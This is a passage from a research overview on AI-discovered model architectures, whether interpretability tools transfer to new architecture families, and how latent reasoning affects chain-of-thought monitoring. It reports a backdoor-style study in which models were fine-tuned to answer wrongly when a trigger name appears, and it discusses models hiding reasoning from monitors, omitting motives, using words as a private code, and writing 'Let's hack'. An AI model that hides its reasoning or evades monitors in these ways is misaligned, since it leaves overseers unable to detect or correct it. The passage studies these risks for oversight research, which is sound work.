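Genesys could design architectures from scratch but did so only 5% of the time. It started with five human designs, including GPT, an ordinary transformer. Its agents altered part of an existing design three-quarters of the time and combined two existing designs a fifth of the time. The system trained 1,062 new designs, most of them very small, and the researchers compared the best five with human designs at 350 million parameters.

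Cheng and colleagues report that the new designs won on six of nine tests, but they compared the best new design on each test with the best human design on that test. Across all nine tests, a new design called Geogate averaged 61.81% and GPT averaged 61.78%. The other four new designs averaged less than GPT. Geogate is also a transformer, with a modified attention mechanism.

The changes in *AutoResearch-RL* are even more ordinary. After 101 attempts, the agent had raised a learning rate, added a known way of stabilising attention, relaxed a limit on the size of training updates and increased the number of layers from 12 to 14. The paper is also weak evidence. It describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic does not release. The agent's best model after one night needed 2.681 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, while an agent in the study by Pepe and colleagues reached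 0.968 on a closely related benchmark (lower is better).

The case study by Safdar and Saadeldin shows most clearly how such an agent works over a long period. Its image classifier could compare channels (the different features computed across an image) but could not use attention to compare regions. Over the first two stages of the project, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, rose by 26.92 points. The agent's first successful idea, adding a feedforward sublayer, accounted for 21.41 of those points. Ordinary transformers already have this component.

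Progress then stalled until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and explicit permission to change code. The share of experiments that altered code rose from 5% to 76%. On the harder ImageNet photographs, 18 further ideas raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. Before the ImageNet stage, the researchers had asked for bolder proposals and listed five example directions, and the agent tried versions of all five.

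Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that their agent selected and adapted ideas from the literature and did not invent new mechanisms. They attribute much of its caution to a rule, chosen by people, that it keep a change only if the result was better than the best so far. Under this rule, the agent would have discarded the first of two changes that improved the result only in combination. The agent could still depart from convention when the evidence was clear. It twice tested splitting attention into several parallel heads, a standard choice in transformers, found that this made its unusual classifier perform worse, and kept a single head.

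ASI-ARCH's designs also drew heavily on human work. A language model attributed about 52% of their components to the library of human papers, 38% to earlier experiments in the search and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share fell to 6.6%, and these designs mostly used familiar components such as gates and convolutions. Yang and colleagues likewise found that agents' methods mostly stayed within human design spaces.

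However, people may not need to compile the library of papers. In a shorter run of 120 designs, ASI-ARCH did about as well with a library compiled by GPT-5.5 as with the researchers' own. The papers in that library still mostly described human research, so AI had taken over selecting ideas more than inventing them.

### Can people read the designs?

Designs from language-model agents are far easier to read than Thompson's circuit. ASI-ARCH instructs its agents to write clean, commented code, and each design comes with a written motivation. Genesys divides every design into a tree of units that people can inspect and compare. This structure is close to the factorization that Flint found missing from search.

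The same is true of some work outside architecture design. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve algorithms by editing their code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). According to Google Cloud, it found a way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* describes the solution as simple code that engineers can easily interpret and debug.

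Flint's counting argument is a poor fit for this kind of search, because a language model doesn't choose among valid programs at random. It has learned from code that people wrote for one another, so its proposals tend to have the names, comments and divisions that programmers use, even where the score gives readability little weight.

FusionGatedFIRNet, the best of ASI-ARCH's finalists, shows how far such reading can go. It builds on DeltaNet's memory, a grid of numbers S that changes at each token t:

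Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Each token supplies a value v to store and a key k that determines where to store it. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns for that key. The update therefore corrects the old entry instead of adding a new one on top of it, and β sets how strong the correction is.

FusionGatedFIRNet runs other paths beside this memory, including local ones that combine nearby tokens. It multiplies each path's output oᵢ by a gate gᵢ and adds the results, giving g₁o₁ + g₂o₂ + … . Related designs compute the gates with a softmax, which forces them to add up to one, so a path can gain weight only if another loses it. FusionGatedFIRNet uses gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−aᵢ)), where the network computes aᵢ separately for each path, so several gates can be close to one at the same time. Each attention head also has a setting that adjusts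 how far back the memory reaches. A programmer could check all of this against the code.

The code doesn't show why the design scores well. Removing the competition between paths may help by letting both local and long-range information through, but it can't be the whole explanation, and FusionGatedFIRNet also changed the memory. HierGateNet kept the competition, only preventing any important path from falling to zero, and still came second among the five finalists. ASI-ARCH estimates each component's contribution by comparing similar designs, not by removing one component at a time in a controlled experiment.

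The written motivation doesn't answer the question either. ASI-ARCH instructs the agent to write the code first and explain it afterwards, before any training run, so the explanation is a guess about what will help. An agent's written plans can also differ from what it does. In the case study, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation. Agents can test their explanations, though. After a success, the same agent nearly always ran an experiment to isolate the new component's contribution.

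The code also doesn't show what a trained model will learn. It specifies how the network computes each gate, but training sets the weights that determine when a gate opens. A gate might open for people's names, or for a pattern that nobody would recognise. The same limit applies to human-designed transformers, and researchers are still working out what trained ones do. In this respect, an architecture found by AI is no less readable than a human-designed one of similar complexity.

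The number of AI-generated designs may be a bigger obstacle to human understanding than the difficulty of any one design. In *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), agents improved the methods in 105 published AI papers and beat their original results, taking about five hours per paper on average. A person can read a new layer in an afternoon, but few people would read ASI-ARCH's 1,773 designs. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the components in all of these designs and trace where the ideas came from. People's knowledge of the whole collection therefore depends partly on a language model's analysis.

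### When the design is itself a network

How readable a search's result is depends heavily on its form, as two recent searches for learning rules show. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) applied a loop like ASI-ARCH's to the algorithms that train language models by reinforcement learning. The results were programs, which people can read. The best beat GRPO, a widely used human-designed algorithm, by up to 12.5 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

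Oh and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning method, in *Nature*. In a human-designed reinforcement learning rule, the learner usually predicts something with a definite meaning, such as how much reward an action will bring, and an equation turns the prediction into a training signal. DiscoRL's learners also make predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the equation. It receives the predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the learner is trained to reduce.

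The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless rule. Many learners use it at the same time, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the learners perform, calculate which small change to the meta-network would have improved that performance, and make that change. A version trained on 57 Atari games also worked in kinds of games it had not encountered. On several benchmarks, DiscoRL outperformed the best existing rules or was competitive with them.

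Oh and colleagues publicly released the rule's weights and code. But the code only describes how to run the meta-network. The rule itself is in the weights, so an engineer who wanted to know whether it sometimes rewards the wrong thing would have no line of code to check. The researchers have interpreted part of the rule by experiment, finding that some of its unlabelled predictions track upcoming large rewards and others track how undecided the learner's future choices will be.

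It may also be possible to turn a learned rule into an explicit algorithm. An earlier team did this for a simpler rule, using what they found in the network, and their algorithm also performed about as well as the best methods of the time. But people can use a learned rule without doing this, whereas someone who designs a rule by hand has to write the equation first.

### AI-found architectures in deployed models

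None of these projects reports a deployed frontier model whose architecture AI found. The nearest case involves Gemini, Google's family of leading models. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. A kernel is a low-level routine that carries out an operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The faster kernel performs the same computations in less time, so Gemini's architecture stayed the same. Since leading developers publish few details of their architectures, outsiders can't rule out that some models already in use contain AI-designed components.

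## Do tools for reading and steering models survive a change of architecture?

Tools for reading and steering language models usually still work after a change of architecture if they need only the activations that one layer passes to the next, which nearly every new design still has. Tools that follow information from token to token depend more on the transformer, so researchers have to rebuild them. Most of the field's work has been on transformers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists work on a broader range of model families as an open problem.

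### How the tools attach to a transformer

A transformer's layers add to each token's list of activations instead of replacing it. If hₗ is the list that reaches layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes, then:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, which makes it a convenient place to attach a tool.

Researchers used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. A linear probe recovers a concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations h, w·h + b, with w and b fitted to examples. Researchers who use such a probe assume that the concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the activations and that this direction keeps its meaning whenever the layer runs.

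A related tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This works only if earlier layers represent tokens in roughly the same way as the last one. The tuned lens relaxes that assumption by learning a small correction for each layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that Colin and colleagues used on vision models, doesn't need a list of concepts. For an activation list x, it computes how active each of its learned features is and then rebuilds x from them:

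fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dᵢ has the same length as x, so an SAE needs a list of numbers at a known place in the network. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer.

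Activation steering changes what a model does by adding a direction d to its activations as it runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative α suppresses the feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the SAE features by activity, found one associated with Chinese and suppressed it, and the model went back to English. Researchers can also get d without an SAE by averaging the difference in activations between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't.

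Circuit tracing is more ambitious, because it tries to show how features produce one another and eventually the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer's feed-forward sublayer does to its input. (The feed-forward sublayer is the part that processes each token separately.) They then run a prompt and, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, treat the attention computations and other input-dependent steps as constants. What remains between two features is multiplication and addition, so software can calculate how much an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t:

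A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t through the frozen network. The result is a graph that explains the model's answer to one prompt. Circuit tracing assumes more about the architecture than the other tools do. The model must have feed-forward sublayers to imitate, attention patterns to freeze, and layers that each run once in a fixed order.

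Even modest changes to the transformer can make interpretability tools harder to use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few of many feed-forward sublayers, called experts, for each token. Researchers often test what an activation does by replacing it and observing how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the replacement may also change which experts run in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the activation's own effect from that of the new routing.

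### State-space and recurrent models

A transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, so researchers can see which ones attention drew on. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent one, compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, much like DeltaNet's memory. The state mixes these tokens together, so researchers have no attention pattern to read or freeze. Mamba also combines the jobs of attention and the feed-forward sublayer in a single block, which leaves no separate sublayer for a transcoder to imitate. Mamba and RWKV do still have a residual stream.

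*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of whether tools for reading and steering transformers also work on recurrent networks. It compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and for some behaviours it had almost no effect in either model. The tuned lens worked in both Mamba and RWKV.

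Paulo and colleagues' probing test matters more for oversight. They fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, which the models had learned to answer truthfully, and tried to recover the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector for flagging Bob prompts as unusual scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84). They did not test circuit methods.

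Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether the two architectures learn the same features. They trained SAEs on a small Mamba model and on Pythia, a small transformer trained on the same text. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same one. Individual neurons hardly matched. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a smaller comparison and also found no systematic divergence.

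The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single punctuation mark or digit. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and anything an overseer would want to detect, such as an intention to deceive, is likely to be complex. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture doesn't fully explain the weaker matches.

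Wang and colleagues also studied the circuit that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen before. Mamba's circuit was similar in structure to the transformer's, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late. A researcher who looked for that information where a transformer would put it could miss it.

Steering needs similar adjustments. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering improved benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models, but the method required choosing both the layer and the group of activations. Steering the same kind of activations at other layers made performance noticeably worse.

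None of these tools can take apart the state, where a recurrent model keeps its memory of the text. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built an SAE for that purpose. For each token, Gated DeltaNet writes a grid of numbers, k vᵀ, into the state. An ordinary SAE feature is a list of numbers and can't replace a grid, so Young made each feature a grid. To test a feature, Young replaced one of the model's writes with the most active feature and measured how much the model's final prediction changed. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, the replacement changed the prediction less than deleting the write did. An equivalent test on Mamba-2 gave 88.1%.

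Substituting SAE features should at least do less damage than deletion, but in some models it didn't do so reliably. It did less damage 45.3% of the time in RWKV-7 and 48% of the time in a larger Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, where chance would be 50%. The SAE for the larger Qwen model reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the features can stand in for what the model does.

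Young also derived a formula for how much a small addition to the state changes the score of a possible next token:

change ≈ G × (w·q) × (v·u)

G is the share of the addition that the model retains, w·q is how strongly a later token reads it, and v·u is how much it favours the token in question. Like circuit tracing, the formula takes the gates and queries from a single run and treats them as fixed. It explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects for the small Qwen model, but did worse than always guessing the average for Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen model. These results suggest that researchers could rebuild circuit tracing for recurrent models, but that each family might need its own version. Published circuit-tracing graphs for recurrent language models are hard to find.

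Recent hybrid models use linear attention in some layers and ordinary attention in others. The Qwen team trained residual-stream SAEs for one such family, Qwen3.5, with the same procedure as for the older Qwen3 transformers, on models of up to 35 billion parameters. However, the steering examples in *Qwen-Scope* all use Qwen3. Attention patterns are still available in a hybrid, but they are less informative. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear attention helps construct the query, which specifies what to retrieve, while ordinary attention carries out the lookup. Attention patterns alone would therefore show what the model retrieved but omit much of the computation that determined what to retrieve.

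### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before each output token. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes two examples. Ouro runs 24 layers four times. Huginn runs four layers 32 times, with two more layers before the loop and two after it, so its eight layers produce 132 steps. Looping lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. It also makes interpretability tools harder to apply, because a layer's number no longer identifies one step of the computation. A probe or SAE fitted to a layer on its first pass may not work on its tenth.

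Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, showed that two lenses can give very different readings of the same activations. They gave Huginn short sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and read its activations with the logit lens and the coda lens, which first passes the activations through Huginn's last two layers. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first looped layer, the logit lens returned digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens could easily have concluded that half the layers had nothing to do with arithmetic.

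Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn works out an intermediate result before the final one, and found little. They note that such reasoning might exist in a form their lenses can't detect. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that when patterns do appear in a model's hidden reasoning, researchers should run controls and causal tests before treating them as explanations of that reasoning.

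Other looped models look more orderly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them on grade-school mathematics problems. In three, including Huginn, each layer's activations and attention patterns quickly became nearly the same on every pass. Because each layer in such a model repeats the same role, a tool fitted to one late pass should also work on the next. The activations of the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, and its behaviour became inconsistent when it ran for more passes than in training.

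Ordinary transformers go through stages, first mixing information between tokens and later refining the prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that each pass through the loop repeated similar stages in most of the looped models, so existing knowledge of transformers still helps in understanding them. Huginn was the exception and resembled no ordinary transformer they knew of, which suggests that the trouble with the lenses may be partly specific to Huginn.

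Engineers' design choices affect this stability. Blayney and colleagues built small untrained models with different designs and found that most settled when the original input was fed back in on every pass, but none settled without it.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model usually starts with every position masked and fills in the text over many steps, working on all positions in parallel rather than from left to right. At each step the network has an ordinary residual stream, but the activations at a given position depend on how much of the text is still masked. A steering direction also has to act on the same text repeatedly as the model revises it.

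In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEs to two diffusion language models, Dream and LLaDA. They kept the SAE formula but had to decide whether to train on masked or unmasked positions, and which positions to steer at each step. They scored steering by how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text, with an adjustment for fluency. The better of Dream's SAEs outscored the one for Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model of the same size, at five of the six layers they tested. At the deepest layer, the scores were 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5.

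This doesn't show that diffusion models are easier to control in general. Wang and colleagues steered Dream at each of 30 steps, so they had many more chances to change the same piece of text. Dream's developers also started from a left-to-right model, so Dream may have inherited some of that model's internal structure.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tested more methods on four diffusion models. It steered each model towards a chosen sentiment, topic or style, and used separate classifiers to measure how clearly the text showed that quality. The table gives the classifiers' average confidence, as a percentage.

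| Model | No steering | Average-difference direction | Probe direction | SAE features, equally at every step | SAE features, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| SEDD | 33.4 | 97.1 | 92.5 | 97.7 | 89.1 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 | 52.8 | 44.9 | 95.0 | 84.8 |
| Dream | 30.8 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 |

The average-difference direction, the method Paulo and colleagues used on Mamba, transferred well to SEDD and Dream but poorly to LLaDA. On MDLM it ruined the text, raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) from 46 to 309. Steering with SAE features worked on all four models, but applying it with equal strength at every step also harmed the text.

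Zhou and colleagues traced that harm to timing. In MDLM, the features for topic reached half their eventual strength after 2% of the steps, and those for sentiment after 23%. In Dream, everything they measured emerged in the last quarter of the steps. Steering a feature after it has settled adds errors without adding much control, so they concentrated the steering on the steps where each feature was forming. For MDLM, this cut perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7 with almost no loss of control. The right schedule differed between models, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

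Circuit tracing has the same problem on a larger scale. *DifFRACT* (2026) rebuilds it for diffusion models that generate images. Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and step, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

### Models whose weights change in use

All the models so far keep the same weights once training ends. Some newer designs go on changing part of themselves as they read, which researchers call test-time training. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the basic rule. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and adjusts a set of fast weights θ so that a function f with those weights does better at returning v when given k:

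θ′ = θ − η∇L(f(k), v)

L measures the error, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the simplest case, f multiplies k by a grid of numbers S, and L is half the squared error. The rule then becomes S′ = S + η(v − Sk)kᵀ, which is DeltaNet's memory update. A recurrent state and a set of changing weights can therefore be the same thing, and Young notes that test-time-training layers reuse this arithmetic. His SAE may be a starting point for the simplest of these layers.

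Some designs go further and change their own weights during use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Titans, which has a separate memory module that it retrains as it runs, based on how surprising the input is. In-Place Test-Time Training rewrites part of an ordinary feed-forward sublayer as the text comes in. A transcoder learns to imitate that sublayer, so after enough updates it would describe a sublayer that no longer exists. A probe's failure could be harder to notice, because the probe would still return a score even if the direction it measures had changed its meaning. Interpretability studies of these models are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much text a model would have to process before a tool became unreliable.

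### Novelty and machine authorship

The table groups the tools by how well they have worked on new architectures. The last row is a prediction based on how the designs work, because tests are lacking.

| Architecture | Carry over with little change | Need rebuilding | Have nothing to attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and recurrent | Probes, SAEs and steering on the residual stream | SAEs for the state; circuit tracing | Readings of attention patterns; transcoders, in Mamba |
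| Looped | Probes and readings of attention patterns | Lenses, which need checking at each layer | None known |
| Diffusion | Simple steering directions, in some models | SAE training, the timing of steering, circuit tracing | Tools that rely on left-to-right order |
| Weights that change in use | Probes on parts that stay fixed | Probes and SAEs on parts that change | Transcoders for a sublayer that keeps changing |

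People designed almost all of these architectures, so the tests show how well tools transfer to unfamiliar designs, but not whether they transfer less well when an AI system found the design. A fair test would apply the same tools to an AI-found layer and a human-designed one from the same family. The best ASI-ARCH design would be a reasonable candidate because it builds on DeltaNet's memory, for which researchers already have some tools. As long as agents mostly rearrange human components, most tools that work on those components should also work on the agents' designs.

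How quickly architectures change may matter more than whether humans or AI systems design them. The first Mamba models appeared in December 2023, and by April 2024 Paulo and colleagues had shown that several residual-stream tools worked on them. But Young's SAE for the state came out in May 2026 and still fails on some models. If AI systems shorten the time between one widely used architecture and the next, developers could be running models before the more detailed tools exist for them, even if each new design is no harder to study than the last.

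## What is lost when a model reasons without writing its reasoning down?

When a model stops writing its reasoning down, its overseers lose a record they could read without analyzing the network's internals. Probes and autoencoders may need rebuilding for a new architecture, but a chain of thought is text whatever the model's design. Architecture still matters because it limits how much a model can work out before it has to write something.

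### Why a transformer has to write

A transformer with 28 layers runs each layer once per token, in order. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information can move up through the layers and forward along the text, but not back down. Layer 5 can build on a result from layer 28 only if the model writes a token that conveys it and then reads that token as input on its next pass.

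This limits how many steps can depend on one another, not how much the model can compute. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds if a machine can add many pairs at once, and transformers are good at such parallel work. Planning is harder to do in a few rounds when each decision depends on the outcome of the last, and computer scientists widely believe that some planning problems can't be solved in a small number of parallel rounds.

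*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit as the longest chain of operations in a network, each on one or two numbers, that doesn't pass through anything people can read. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, that chain has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂T operations when the text is T tokens long, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this bound. Writing a chain of thought adds far more computation, since each token starts another pass, but every pass begins from text that an overseer can read.

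*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that opaque depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. Among the open models that write out a chain of thought, it found none with an opaque depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly lengthened models' reasoning by having them write more.

### What the 2025 position paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* based its case for monitoring on the limit to how much serial reasoning a model can do in one pass. If a task needs more, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually understand that text, because pretraining on human writing gives a model a strong tendency to use words as people do. The architecture doesn't guarantee that they can, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code.

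The paper distinguishes a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. A model may be unable to carry out a long cyberattack without writing down a plan. A model that follows instructions on a web page to transfer money needs no plan, but may mention the page anyway out of habit. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack", for example. Such habits could disappear if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning, or if developers penalise long reasoning, so monitoring is more reliable when a model needs to write its reasoning down. The paper leaves open whether all of the most serious harms require long reasoning.

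Even when a model has to write out reasoning to complete a task, the text can leave out what an overseer wants to know. The model might have to write out a calculation but not its reason for wanting the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore distinguishes monitoring why a model gave an answer from monitoring how it got there. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), monitoring can fail because the text omits the relevant information, because nobody can decipher the text, or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Better monitors can help with the last two problems, but they can't recover information that was left out. Such omissions could become routine with latent reasoning, which the model doesn't write down.

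The position paper asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and use them when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it deployed an architecture without a readable chain of thought. The paper accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a dramatic improvement in alignment.

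The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made similar recommendations in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, one of the position paper's lead authors, welcomed the fact that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now discuss the subject.

### Two ways round the limit

A model can reason for longer without writing by taking its own activations as input instead of tokens. Normally, each pass starts from a list of numbers that represents the last token written. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut, which uses the last layer's activations as the next input instead. The model does this for a set number of steps, called continuous thoughts, before it goes back to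 writing.

These lists can hold far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits. A list of 4,096 sixteen-bit activations can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. The list also carries information from the last layer back to the first without producing anything that people can read.

The other way is recurrent depth, or looping some of the layers as Huginn does. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe how Huginn's entry layers turn the text into activations e. Its looped block R then updates a state s, which starts out random:

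sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

The exit layers turn the final state into token probabilities. Training varied the number of loops r at random, with an average of about 32, so users can choose how many loops the model runs. Geiping and colleagues thought it wasteful to reduce every computationally intensive piece of internal reasoning to a single word. They also hoped that loops would capture reasoning that is hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

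A looped model's effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus the number of looped layers times the number of loops. Suppose our 28-layer model has 4 entry layers, 20 middle layers and 4 exit layers. If it runs the middle layers three times, its effective depth rises from 28 to 4 + 3 × 20 + 4 = 68, with no new weights.

Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for converting layers into serial operations in a standard transformer:

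depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂d⌉ + ⌈log₂S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per token and S the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂n rounds. With 4,096 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations.

| Version of the 28-layer model | Layers between readable steps | Approximate serial depth |
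|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 2,296 |
| Middle 20 layers run three times | 68 | 5,576 |
| 100 continuous thoughts in a row | 2,800 | 229,600 |

With Coconut, opaque depth grows for as long as the model keeps thinking without writing. Looping multiplies the depth of part of the network, usually by a number the developer sets. A looped model need not be unusually deep, since a 60-layer block run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling the depth would match years of growth in ordinary models. Looping has some practical limits, because each loop adds delay and, in standard implementations, needs its own stored attention data, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out.

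All these figures depend on what counts as readable. For example, Google's DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over as many as 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't.

### Capacity is not the same as use

A model that can pass itself 65,536 bits may use them to store just one intermediate sum. The comparison with a 17-bit token also exaggerates the change, because attention already gives later forward passes access to the activations of earlier tokens. Only information that returns to the lower layers must be encoded in the token.

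Hao and colleagues ran the experiments that show this best. They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and problems with written step-by-step solutions. They replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts and trained the model, then replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. For comparison, they gave other models the same staged training but put meaningless "pause" tokens, or nothing, where the continuous thoughts would go. They tested the models on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through linked concepts.

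| Method | GSM8k accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answer, ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training with nothing added | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut seemed to use its extra capacity to search several paths at once. In one puzzle, the most probable next step after one continuous thought had a probability of only 0.33. After another thought, a step that followed from a different option had a probability of 0.87. But pause tokens, which carry no such information, did almost as well, so most of the improvement must have come from the staged training. On GSM8k, continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens, though Coconut still fell short of written reasoning.

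Coconut also needed to learn from human-style solutions. Without training stages that gradually replaced written steps with latent ones, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model that answered directly. At least in this small model, training on questions and answers alone did not produce useful latent reasoning.

Looped models allow a more direct test of whether extra capacity makes the text less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses ByteDance's Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of loops without retraining. In five of its eight tasks, the user offered a correct guess at the answer. One version of the test instructed the model not to reveal what had driven its answer. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the guess. The score accounted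 for questions that the first model would have answered correctly without the guess.

Raising the number of loops from four to eight cut the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks changed much less. Neither accuracy nor the length of the reasoning explained the pattern. In a puzzle about matching students to book chapters, the text mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six, and never with eight.

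Because the weights stay the same, this is some of the cleanest evidence that opaque depth itself can reduce monitorability. However, Ouro uses four loops by default, and earlier work found that it behaves inconsistently when it runs for more loops than in training. Part of the drop could come from running the model outside its normal range, even though its accuracy held up. Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary ones. It averaged 78.8% on the same test, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. Its training differed from theirs in many ways, but the result shows that a looped model can be as monitorable as ordinary ones.

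### Can overseers read the hidden reasoning instead?

Without written reasoning, overseers could still try to read the model's activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this on versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One version answered directly and another wrote out its steps. Two more, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in continuous thoughts, which they had learned to do by imitating written reasoning. SIM-CoT also had a decoder trained to turn each continuous thought back into the written step it had replaced.

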